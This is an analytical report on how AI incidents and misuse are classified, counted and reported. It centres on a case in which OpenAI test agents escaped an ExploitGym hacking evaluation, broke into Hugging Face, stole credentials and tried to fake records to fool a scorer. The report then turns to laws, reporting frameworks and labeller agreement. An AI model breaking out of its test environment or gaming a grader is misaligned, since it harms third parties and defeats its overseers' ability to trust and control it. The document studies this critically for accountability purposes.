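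ATT&CK fits the event much better, because an analyst can recognise a step such as stealing passwords without knowing who the attacker is. Elastic matched each stage of the intrusion to detection rules it already offered customers. Elastic sells those rules, so it had a reason to find a match, but the stages it lists are familiar. The ATT&CK labels would be much the same for GTG-1002, the spying group in Anthropic's study, even though that group had human operators.

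The agents' efforts to hide their cheating are harder to label. METR found that about 7 percent of the records it examined contained faked entries, all of them small tests. The agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer, whereas an intruder who falsifies records usually wants to deceive the victim's security staff. An analyst could reasonably classify this as Stealth, or leave it out because it had nothing to do with Hugging Face's defences.

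The CVE list covers a smaller part of the event. The agents used previously unknown flaws in a software product that OpenAI ran internally. OpenAI reported the flaws to the maker, and one now has a CVE identifier, which will help other companies that use the product. But the list leaves out the exposed logins, because they were not a flaw in any product, and a count of its entries would treat a flaw used in the break-in the same as one that a researcher found.

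"Malfunction" is an awkward word for what the models did, because they had not broken down. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and it found that training had sometimes rewarded the model for getting around obstacles in ways nobody intended. Classifying the intrusion as a malfunction directs attention to its cause, but is less useful to Hugging Face, which had to rebuild computers and replace its credentials whatever the cause was.

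California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, chose the last classification when he sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* refers to OpenAI's "loss of control", but it also calls the event "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment.

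Each side in the lawsuit has an interest in how the event is described. OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singled the company out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" had identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Presenting the event as part of a problem the whole field shares helps OpenAI answer the accusation of negligence. Calling it "OpenAI's attack" helps the prosecutor by making the company responsible. The two descriptions can both be accurate, since a company can be careless with a technology that nobody fully controls.

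### One incident or eighty

Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The state claims that OpenAI had disclosed just 28 of them, according to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026).

On July 28, OpenAI wrote that it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the attack on Hugging Face. It did find a few cases where its models used exposed logins to enter accounts on other services, including four accounts connected with the Hugging Face attack. A week later, OpenAI (2026) added that two outside testing partners had also seen its models go beyond the limits of their tests.

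OpenAI's statement and the state's figure do not necessarily conflict. There could easily be 80 incidents if the term covers every time an agent entered a system without permission, but there may be only one if it covers only break-ins to a whole platform. Even the Hugging Face attack alone can be counted as one intrusion, about 700 agents, or more than 17,000 events in the victim's log.

The figure of 80 also depends on what OpenAI's staff had noticed and recorded. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken over the administrator controls of an internal service. They took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found. The tests resumed on July 7, and the attack on Hugging Face began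 within days.

The response in June may have been mild partly because staff knew the activity came from a hacking test, where hacking is expected, and so had less reason to worry about it. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

SiliconANGLE quotes OpenAI as saying, "Historically, we have treated misalignment largely as a research question". OpenAI described misaligned behaviour in research publications, as it did with a separate case involving a wiki. It treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident because the agents had compromised both companies' systems. The same kind of misbehaviour could therefore appear in a research paper or a public security notice, depending on how much damage it did.

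### Which laws required a report

California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, was in force throughout July 2026. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) summarises the four kinds:

- access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or changes to or theft of them, without permission and "that results in death or bodily injury"
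- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model "that causes death or bodily injury"
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques to subvert developer controls" in a way that increases catastrophic risk

The attack on Hugging Face fits the ordinary meaning of "loss of control", but nobody is known to have been hurt, so it does not meet the third definition. It does not meet the first for the same reason, and also because the agents were after information about a test, not a model's weights. The second is also unlikely to apply. SB 53 counts cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight as a possible source of catastrophic risk only if one incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

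The remaining category is deception, since the agents tried to falsify records to deceive the automatic scorer. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors rely on. It could also argue that a scorer is not one of the developer's controls, though the state could reply that the rule is meant to cover faking records to an evaluator. SB 53 also excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exception probably would not help OpenAI, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, but the state would still have to show that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

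The legislature narrowed these definitions deliberately. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill lists an amendment that limits some kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". This spares developers and officials many minor reports, but it also means that a break-in by hundreds of agents may be reportable only because some of them tried to cheat a scorer.

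The due date for a report is also unclear. Developers have 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. OpenAI says that its monitoring raised an alert on July 19 and that it connected the activity with Hugging Face on July 20. Counting from July 20, a report would have been due on August 4. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) likewise puts the discovery about a week after the breach. But if the takeover of the internal service, which responders found on July 5, was itself reportable, that report was due on July 20, the day before OpenAI told the public anything.

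A separate provision of the California Legislature's *SB 53* requires large developers to send the same office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This covers the research model's setting better than the incident rules do, but the summaries describe expected risks rather than record what went wrong.

Outsiders will learn little from the reports in any case. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) notes that from January 1, 2027 the office must produce a yearly report that anonymises and combines the information. If that report gives a total, readers may be unable to tell whether it includes the attack on Hugging Face.

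Bonta may not have needed SB 53 to sue. His complaint's title page cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. But the unfair-competition law also lets the state sue over breaches of other laws, so the title page doesn't show whether he considers the attack reportable under SB 53.

New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have suited this case much better than California's law. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously in ways no user requested, even if no one was injured, as long as this was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. But CalMatters (2025) reported that New York would largely rewrite its law to match California's wording. Matching definitions make the two states'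 figures easier to compare, but both states may then miss the same cases.

The European Union's AI Act had required makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce this until August 2, 2026. The act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of several harms, including death, serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property. Damage to a company's computers might count as harm to property, but Hugging Face is not a typical example of critical infrastructure.

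The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, which OpenAI has signed, sets a five-day deadline for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. But the AI Act largely exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, and about 95 percent of the agents ran on such a model. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, and one of its agents ran commands on a Hugging Face production machine. Whether OpenAI had to report the attack in Europe might therefore depend on the other 5 percent of agents.

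The European definition is broader than a misuse category because it includes "malfunctioning", which doesn't require anyone to have intended harm. But all three laws depend mainly on consequences. If the agents had entered a hospital's network and a patient had died, the case would have been reportable in California as a loss of control, even if the models' behaviour and OpenAI's precautions had been the same.

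### Intent or behaviour first

There is a good case for keeping misuse and autonomous misbehaviour in separate categories, because they have different causes and so need different remedies. A company can stop a criminal customer by closing an account, checking identities or telling the police, but these measures would not have stopped the ExploitGym agents. OpenAI's planned remedies include stronger barriers around its tests, monitoring of the models' written reasoning, and changes to training.

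Finding the cause of misbehaviour also takes a different kind of inquiry. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that outside researchers should be able to ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work. A model's training history is of little use when investigating a phishing gang, but it contained relevant evidence in this case. OpenAI found that the rate at which the research model probed its surroundings without permission rose during one of its training runs.

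A combined total would also be misleading. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts for hacking and then has an incident like this one. If it adds one to the total, readers won't notice the incident. If it adds 700, one for each agent, readers will think that hacking by customers rose by 7 percent.

The argument for recording behaviour first is that people often learn the intent late, or never. Hugging Face knew within days that somebody or something had broken in, stolen credentials and moved between its systems, but not whether a criminal, a government or a test had caused this. The table shows how an entry for the intrusion would have changed as more became known.

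| Field | July 16 | July 21 | August 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Break-in, stolen credentials, movement between systems | The same | The same, in more detail |
| Who acted | AI agents of unknown origin | OpenAI's agents | About 700 agents, mostly using one research model |
| Who directed them | An unidentified attacker | Nobody | Nobody |
| Apparent goal | Unknown | To obtain test solutions | Solutions, according to OpenAI; mainly to understand the scorer, according to METR |

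A database that sorted cases by intent would have filed this intrusion under criminal misuse on July 16 and had to reclassify it on July 21. Anyone who had downloaded the July 16 version would still be counting it as a criminal cyberattack. The behaviour field stayed valid throughout. The agents' goal was still in dispute at the end of August, even though OpenAI and METR had both read the agents' reasoning, which investigators cannot do with human suspects.

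"Intent" is also ambiguous when agents are involved. No person intended the attack, but the agents pursued a goal, assigned one another tasks and wrote that their actions were out of bounds. One analyst might mark the case "unintentional" because OpenAI did not want it, while another might mark it "intentional" because the agents acted on purpose. Separate fields for who acted and who directed them would let analysts record the case without having to classify its intent.

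Behaviour alone does not show whether an action was a break-in. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so the same action could be a correct answer inside the test and a break-in outside it. Professional security testers also do much of what criminals do. The difference is whether the system's owner gave permission, which is usually much easier to establish than a motive. OpenAI had authorised attacks on the test's target programs, but Hugging Face had not authorised any on its systems. A record of the behaviour and the lack of permission would have been correct on July 16. OpenAI could have made a similar record on June 27, when its staff traced the scanning to a test and let it continue.

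## What companies must share before their counts can be compared

California's attorney general and OpenAI had no common definition of an incident, so nobody could compare their accounts. Figures for ordinary misuse have the same problem and can differ widely even when the facts are identical.

### Forty operations, three reports

Suppose three AI companies each find the same misuse in the same six months: forty operations that use 165 accounts between them.

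| Operations | Accounts used by each | Accounts in total |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 25 |
| 10 | 4 | 40 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 |
| 40 | | 165 |

One company reports 165 banned accounts, another reports 40 operations, and a third publishes five case studies, one for each of its largest operations. These figures count different things, so they don't show that the first company had 33 times as much misuse as the third.

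The unit a company counts can also change which kind of misuse looks most common. Suppose 18 of the operations involve only fraud, 12 involve only malware and 10 involve both. If the 18 fraud-only operations consist of the five largest and 13 that used one account each, they make up 45 percent of operations but 68 percent of accounts (113 of 165). All five case studies would be about fraud, so their readers wouldn't learn from them that the company had also found malware.

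The number of malware operations depends on what the company does with the ten that are both.

| Rule for operations that are both | Fraud | Malware | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| File them under fraud | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| File them under malware | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Count them in both categories | 28 | 22 | 50 |
| Put them in a separate "mixed" category | 18 | 12 | 30 |

All four rules are reasonable, but a company that filed mixed cases under fraud one year and under malware the next would report an 83 percent rise in malware from an identical set of cases.

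### Six conditions for comparing two counts

A difference between two companies' figures is evidence of a difference in misuse only if the companies have, or a reader can adjust for:

1. The same unit of count.
2. The same inclusion threshold. A company that reports only operations with at least four accounts would leave out 25 of the forty operations but only 25 of the 165 accounts.
3. The same rule for mixed cases.
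4. The same version of the taxonomy.
5. A denominator, such as the number of active accounts.
6. An estimate of how much misuse each company fails to detect.

Shared definitions ensure that two counts mean the same thing, but the counts still don't show how common misuse is, because a company with more customers will usually find more of it. A company that banned 165 accounts would have a rate of 16.5 per 100,000 if it had a million active accounts, but only 1.65 per 100,000 if it had ten million.

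*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from self-driving cars. American regulators recorded 537 crashes that fitted the researchers' criteria in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, about 1.9 times as many. But the distance these cars drove grew to about 3.3 times its earlier level, from roughly 57 million miles to 187 million. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4, although the researchers had to estimate the mileage from several partial sources. An AI company wouldn't have to estimate its number of accounts and messages, because it has those figures already.

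Undetected misuse is much harder to measure. A company can estimate it by comparing two independent searches, as ecologists do to estimate animal populations. Suppose a company's classifier finds 30 of the forty operations, its investigators find 20, and 10 are on both lists. The classifier caught half of the operations that the investigators found. If it catches half of all operations, there are 60 in total, and the company has missed 20. This is probably an underestimate, because careless offenders are easier for both the classifier and the investigators to find.

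A company could also estimate how many misusing accounts it has missed by reviewing a random sample of accounts that nobody has flagged. If reviewers read 10,000 of ten million unflagged accounts and found two cases of misuse, the best estimate would be 2,000 missed accounts, but the 95 percent interval would run from about 240 to 7,200. The company would have to read the conversations of thousands of customers who had done nothing wrong.

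Most of the six conditions can be met without revealing anything about customers or investigations.

| What the company publishes | What it might expose |
|---|---|
| Unit, threshold, labelling rule and taxonomy version | Almost nothing, since these are definitions |
| Totals for each category | An investigation, if a category holds only one or two cases |
| Number of active accounts | Commercial information |
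| Estimated share of misuse missed | Which kinds of misuse are easiest to get away with |

Offenders would gain nothing from learning that a company reports only operations with four or more accounts, because the company still bans the smaller ones. To protect investigations, the company could publish "fewer than five" instead of very small totals. A rounded number of accounts is precise enough to calculate a rate. The only really dangerous figure to publish is the share of misuse the company misses, because a scammer could learn from it that the company catches most malware but few romance scams. The company could publish one estimate for all categories combined, or give the details only to an auditor.

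### Measuring agreement between labellers

Two companies can adopt the same written rules and still apply them differently. A common measure of inter-coder agreement is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two analysts each label the same 100 cases as "cyber" or "other", a kappa of 1 means they agreed on every case, and a kappa of 0 means they agreed no more often than they would by chance.

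| | Analyst B: cyber | Analyst B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A: cyber | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Analyst A: other | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two analysts agree on 84 of the 100 cases, but each calls 80 percent of cases "cyber", so they would often agree even if they labelled at random at those rates. Both would say "cyber" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of cases and "other" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent, which makes chance agreement 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.50. If each analyst had called only half the cases "cyber" and they had still agreed on 84, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.68.

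Both analysts report 80 cyber cases, so their totals match even though they disagree about 16 cases. The rarer label, "other", is less reliable, because both analysts chose it for only 12 of the 28 cases where at least one did. If a company published only the totals, readers could not see these disagreements.

Kappa is also uncertain when few items are compared. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* compares an expert ranking of AI security risks with a ranking based on recorded incidents. Only 17 risks could be compared. Kappa was 0.20, with a 90 percent interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement may have been no better than chance.

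### Agreement on ATT&CK labels

Specialists who map written threat reports to ATT&CK agree fairly well if they have had enough preparation. For *CTI2TTP* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), analysts labelled 150 reports sentence by sentence after passing a test on 30 sample sentences, reading a 20-page guide and practising on five reports. Their kappa was 0.76 for techniques, and they did not label sub-techniques. Disagreements commonly arose when a sentence described two actions, such as stealing a password and then moving to another computer, and the analysts differed over which technique was the main one. Even trained analysts therefore need a rule for sentences that describe more than one action.

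Das, Banik and colleagues (2026) set an easier task in *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities*. Two researchers judged whether 147 existing ATT&CK labels were right, partly right or wrong, and they agreed on 132 (90 percent). Kappa was only 0.67, even with near misses penalised less, because most of the labels were right and chance agreement was therefore high. The team eventually changed or dropped 34 labels, which equals the 15 the researchers had disagreed about plus the 19 both had found fault with.

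Two people can apply different numbers of labels to the same report. In *CTI-HAL* (2025), one annotator made 22 annotations on a report about a suspected phishing campaign by the Russian group APT29, and another made 19. Their average agreement over all the APT29 reports was 0.70 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa.

These results are probably better than AI companies would achieve at first, because the labellers worked from finished reports in which somebody had already explained the attack. A company's staff have to interpret raw conversations. Without common guidance, agreement can be far worse. The security vendors that Virkud and colleagues studied agreed on only 12.5 percent of their labels for the same threats, although that figure is not a kappa.

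MITRE's catalogue has gaps too. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025) searched for explicit technique identifiers in the reports that ATT&CK cites. Only 13.2 percent of the reports contained any, but those reports mentioned 470 techniques, more than the 451 that ATT&CK had linked to all its hacking groups combined. A count of the techniques a group uses therefore depends partly on how thoroughly someone read the reports.

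Language models can do this work much faster, but they introduce another difference between companies. In *A SoK for SoCs*, Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) ran 45 malware samples in an isolated test system and gave the records to three models. Two analysts had found 254 techniques in the same records.

| Labeller | Techniques reported | Of these, correct | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two analysts | 254 | (reference) | (reference) |
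| Claude Opus 4.8 | 388 | 227 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 303 | 201 | 0.72 |
| GLM 5.2 | 260 | 186 | 0.72 |

All three models have almost the same F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false techniques. Yet a company that used Claude Opus 4.8 would report 49 percent more techniques than one that used GLM 5.2 on the same malware. GLM 5.2's total is nearly correct only because its 74 false techniques roughly cancel out the 68 it missed. Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes, but companies should still name the model that assigned their labels, as well as the taxonomy version.

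Das and colleagues also tested four models that can run on an ordinary computer. The best model agreed with the final labels at a kappa of 0.80, while the two people agreed with each other at 0.67. The two people had settled the final labels by discussion, so the higher figure doesn't show that the model was a better judge than either of them.

### Agreement on AI incidents

People who classify AI incidents usually work from news stories, which often leave out the facts they need. Mengesha and colleagues asked people to decide whether each incident in a sample fitted a precisely worded question. Average agreement between people, measured by kappa, was 0.56 for a question about injuries and damage from self-driving vehicles and 0.68 for one about chatbots and self-harm. A language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with the people somewhat better than they agreed with one another (0.69 and 0.81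 on the same questions).

The test, which the researchers call a sanity check, involved only three people for one question, four for the other, and a single run of one model. But 0.56 is low for a nearly yes-or-no decision, which suggests that two incident databases could report quite different totals for the same year.

Some taxonomies are published without any measure of agreement between the people applying them. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* reports that its categories covered all 133 incidents its author reviewed. He put 81 of them (61 percent) under "Misuse". Full coverage is easy to achieve with broad categories, since a single category called "AI incident" would also cover every case. The paper gives no figure for how often a second person would have chosen the same category.

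### The OECD's 29 criteria

The OECD has proposed a common form for reporting AI incidents. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) reduced 88 possible criteria from four existing schemes to 29. Seven of these are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system was related to the incident, who is submitting the report, supporting material, severity and type of harm.

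The date, the name of the AI system and the name of its developer are all optional, so a database of reports with only the mandatory fields could not give a reliable total for one company in one year.

The forty operations would also be hard to find in such a database. An incident can be a single event or a "series of events", so a gang that ran three operations might appear once or three times. An operation that the company stopped before it did any harm would be a "hazard", not an incident. Fraud and malware would both usually count as "economic/property" harm, so there would be no separate malware category and the difference between 12 and 22 would not show. One of the options for how the AI system was related to the incident is "overreliance and intentional misuse", which groups cases where someone trusted a chatbot too much with cases where a criminal used one.

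The form has an optional field for how widely a system is deployed, from a pilot project to several countries or sectors. This is the closest the form comes to providing a denominator. It has no field for the version of the form used.

Perset and colleagues designed the form to help governments understand incidents, which it does reasonably well, so it would be unfair to expect it to settle comparisons between companies. Anyone can submit a report. *When it comes to AI incidents*, a post on the OECD's AI website, reports that two standards bodies, ETSI and ISO, have considered building on the form. The post also warns that security teams might not adopt it because it lacks information they need.

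### The Frontier Model Forum's three categories

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they agreed to share three kinds of information with one another:

- vulnerabilities and other flaws in models, such as jailbreaks
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them
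- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks

These categories mostly cover dangerous abilities and attacks on AI, and they leave out much ordinary misuse. If one of the forty operations used a new jailbreak to get malware, the company could share the jailbreak with the other members, but it would have no category for the people robbed using the malware. The agreement also lets members use the information for only nine purposes, which include improving safeguards and testing models but not publishing comparable misuse figures.

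The arrangement seems to help the members. In *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and used what they learned to improve their models. Outsiders can't check this, but a company that receives a working jailbreak can test it on its own model the same day, however the sender categorized it.

The Forum's brief of May 2026, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, comes closer to addressing comparison. It distinguishes voluntary sharing from formal reports to a government, and warns that vague definitions will lead companies to report inconsistently, "undermining comparability and eroding confidence in the data". It recommends definitions with concrete thresholds, written with input from the companies that will have to report.

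This is good advice, but the Frontier Model Forum proposes no thresholds, and its members would benefit from narrow ones. In slides for a workshop two days later, the Forum said it was not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, published the third proposal on August 4, 2026, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. It is a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). According to the foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), members would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, and SAFE would look for recurring failures. Hugging Face helped write the draft, along with Cisco, CrowdStrike, NVIDIA and Red Hat.

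Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a proposal under which members would warn affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a first report within four business days. They would publish preliminary facts within 30 days when appropriate, and an update on their repairs within 90 days.

The draft also states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a company would have to report an agent's break-in even if the agent had believed it was in a simulation. This avoids much of the difficulty California's law has with the July attack.

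An early report might have been useful, though people might not have acted on it in time. OpenAI's staff discovered on July 5 that agents had taken over an internal service. If SAFE had existed and had counted this as a near miss, the first report would have been due on July 9, two days before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

SAFE would help little with the forty operations, because most fraud is not an AI security incident. Its announcement includes no denominator and no estimate of undetected cases. Members would preserve evidence, including prompts, agents' records and permissions, which would at least let an investigator count an incident again under a different rule. Channel Dive noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic did not belong to the alliance behind the draft, so the exchange might lack reports from two of the companies that matter most.

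### Cost

A company that bans millions of accounts could label a random sample of them to a common standard, since labelling every case would be very expensive. With a sample of 1,000 accounts, it could estimate each category's share of all bans to within about three percentage points. If two people each spent ten minutes on every sampled account, the work would take about 330 hours, and the company could also calculate kappa from their labels.

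A small company would need nearly as large a sample as a large one for the same precision, and would find it harder to review. It could settle for 250 accounts and a margin of error of about six percentage points. Sampling also fails for rare and serious misuse. If one banned account in 10,000 involved biological weapons, a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none, so companies would have to count every such case.

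### Secrecy

Vasan and colleagues surveyed 18 people who produce and share threat intelligence, and 17 named exposing private information as a difficulty. Software can't yet solve this problem. The researchers added 92 identifying details about an invented victim to four real incident reports and asked three models to remove them. When told to put privacy first, the models missed at most three details, but GPT-5.5 also deleted 50 items that identified nobody. When told to keep the reports useful, the models missed three to ten details.

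This is a serious objection to sharing case files, but companies can share totals and definitions without them. Measuring agreement between companies is harder because their staff would have to label the same cases, though these could be invented. Vasan and colleagues re-enacted five real attacks on a test network to get evidence they could study freely, and somebody could write 100 fictional account histories for every company to label. If one company labelled 30 of them as fraud and another labelled 45, readers would know how much of the gap between the companies' real figures might come from labelling.

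### Legal exposure

Companies also worry that regulators, courts or competitors will use what they disclose. The Forum warns that if sharing information can trigger a duty to report it, companies "will rationally limit what they share". Agreements between competitors can raise antitrust problems, which the Forum had to deal with before its members could exchange anything.

SAFE relies on confidentiality. The Linux Foundation compares it to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary, confidential reports so that the aviation industry can learn from them. Confidentiality probably encourages people to report mistakes, but it prevents outsiders from counting the cases again themselves, as researchers did with the EU's moderation database. A neutral body could collect the cases in confidence and publish totals under common rules, so that readers could compare the totals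 without seeing the companies' files.

Withholding its count may not protect a company. OpenAI never published a comparable count of its incidents, and the public saw California's figure of 80 instead.

### Agreeing on categories too early

A common scheme could also lock in categories that turn out to be wrong. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used an existing taxonomy of ways to reduce AI risk to classify how companies, governments and others had responded to real incidents. They had to add four categories, for responses such as lawsuits and denials. These four received 37 to 42 percent of all labels, depending on the database. The older taxonomy was not made for this purpose, but if everyone had been required to use it, a large share of the responses would have been put in a poorly fitting category or under "other".

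Waiting also has drawbacks. Perset and colleagues argue that aligning countries' reporting systems after each country has built its own would be "costly and inefficient". The Forum likewise expects today's arrangements to be hard to change if a major incident forces quick decisions.

Companies could reconcile the two concerns by sharing only a few broad categories and keeping their own detailed ones underneath. A company could add "voice-clone scams" whenever it needed to and map it to the shared category "fraud". The shared categories would rarely change and would carry a version number. For a year after each change, companies could publish their totals under both versions to show how much of any rise or fall came from the new rules.

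Broad categories may also be a little easier to apply consistently. *Beyond Single Reports* (Haque, Hamer and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 automated ways of mapping reports to ATT&CK. Up to a third of the wrong labels came from confusing techniques with similar descriptions, and about four-fifths of those pairs belonged to the same tactic. Counting tactics instead of techniques would therefore hide up to about a quarter of the errors. But merging one level can make little difference. In Vasan and colleagues' test, the models' F1 scores were only four to six points higher for techniques than for sub-techniques.

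A crosswalk between companies' categories has to show which cases don't fit. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a database of failures by AI agents, links each record to one or more risks on a list from the security non-profit OWASP and marks the records that fall outside the list. If a company forced every case into a shared category, its figures would look complete, and readers would miss a new kind of misuse.

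Several taxonomies can describe the same cases. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, hosts some that classify why an incident happened and others that classify the harm it caused. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database, so a total from one can't be compared with a total from another. A short list of categories that companies apply to every case, or to a random sample, would be more useful for comparison than a detailed list that they apply only to the cases they have time to classify.

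For the forty operations, the shared layer could be as simple as two yes-or-no fields, one for fraud and one for malware. The company would then report that 18 operations involved only fraud, 12 only malware and 10 both. To compare these with a competitor's malware count, a reader would use 12 if the competitor excluded operations that also involved fraud, or 22 if it included them.
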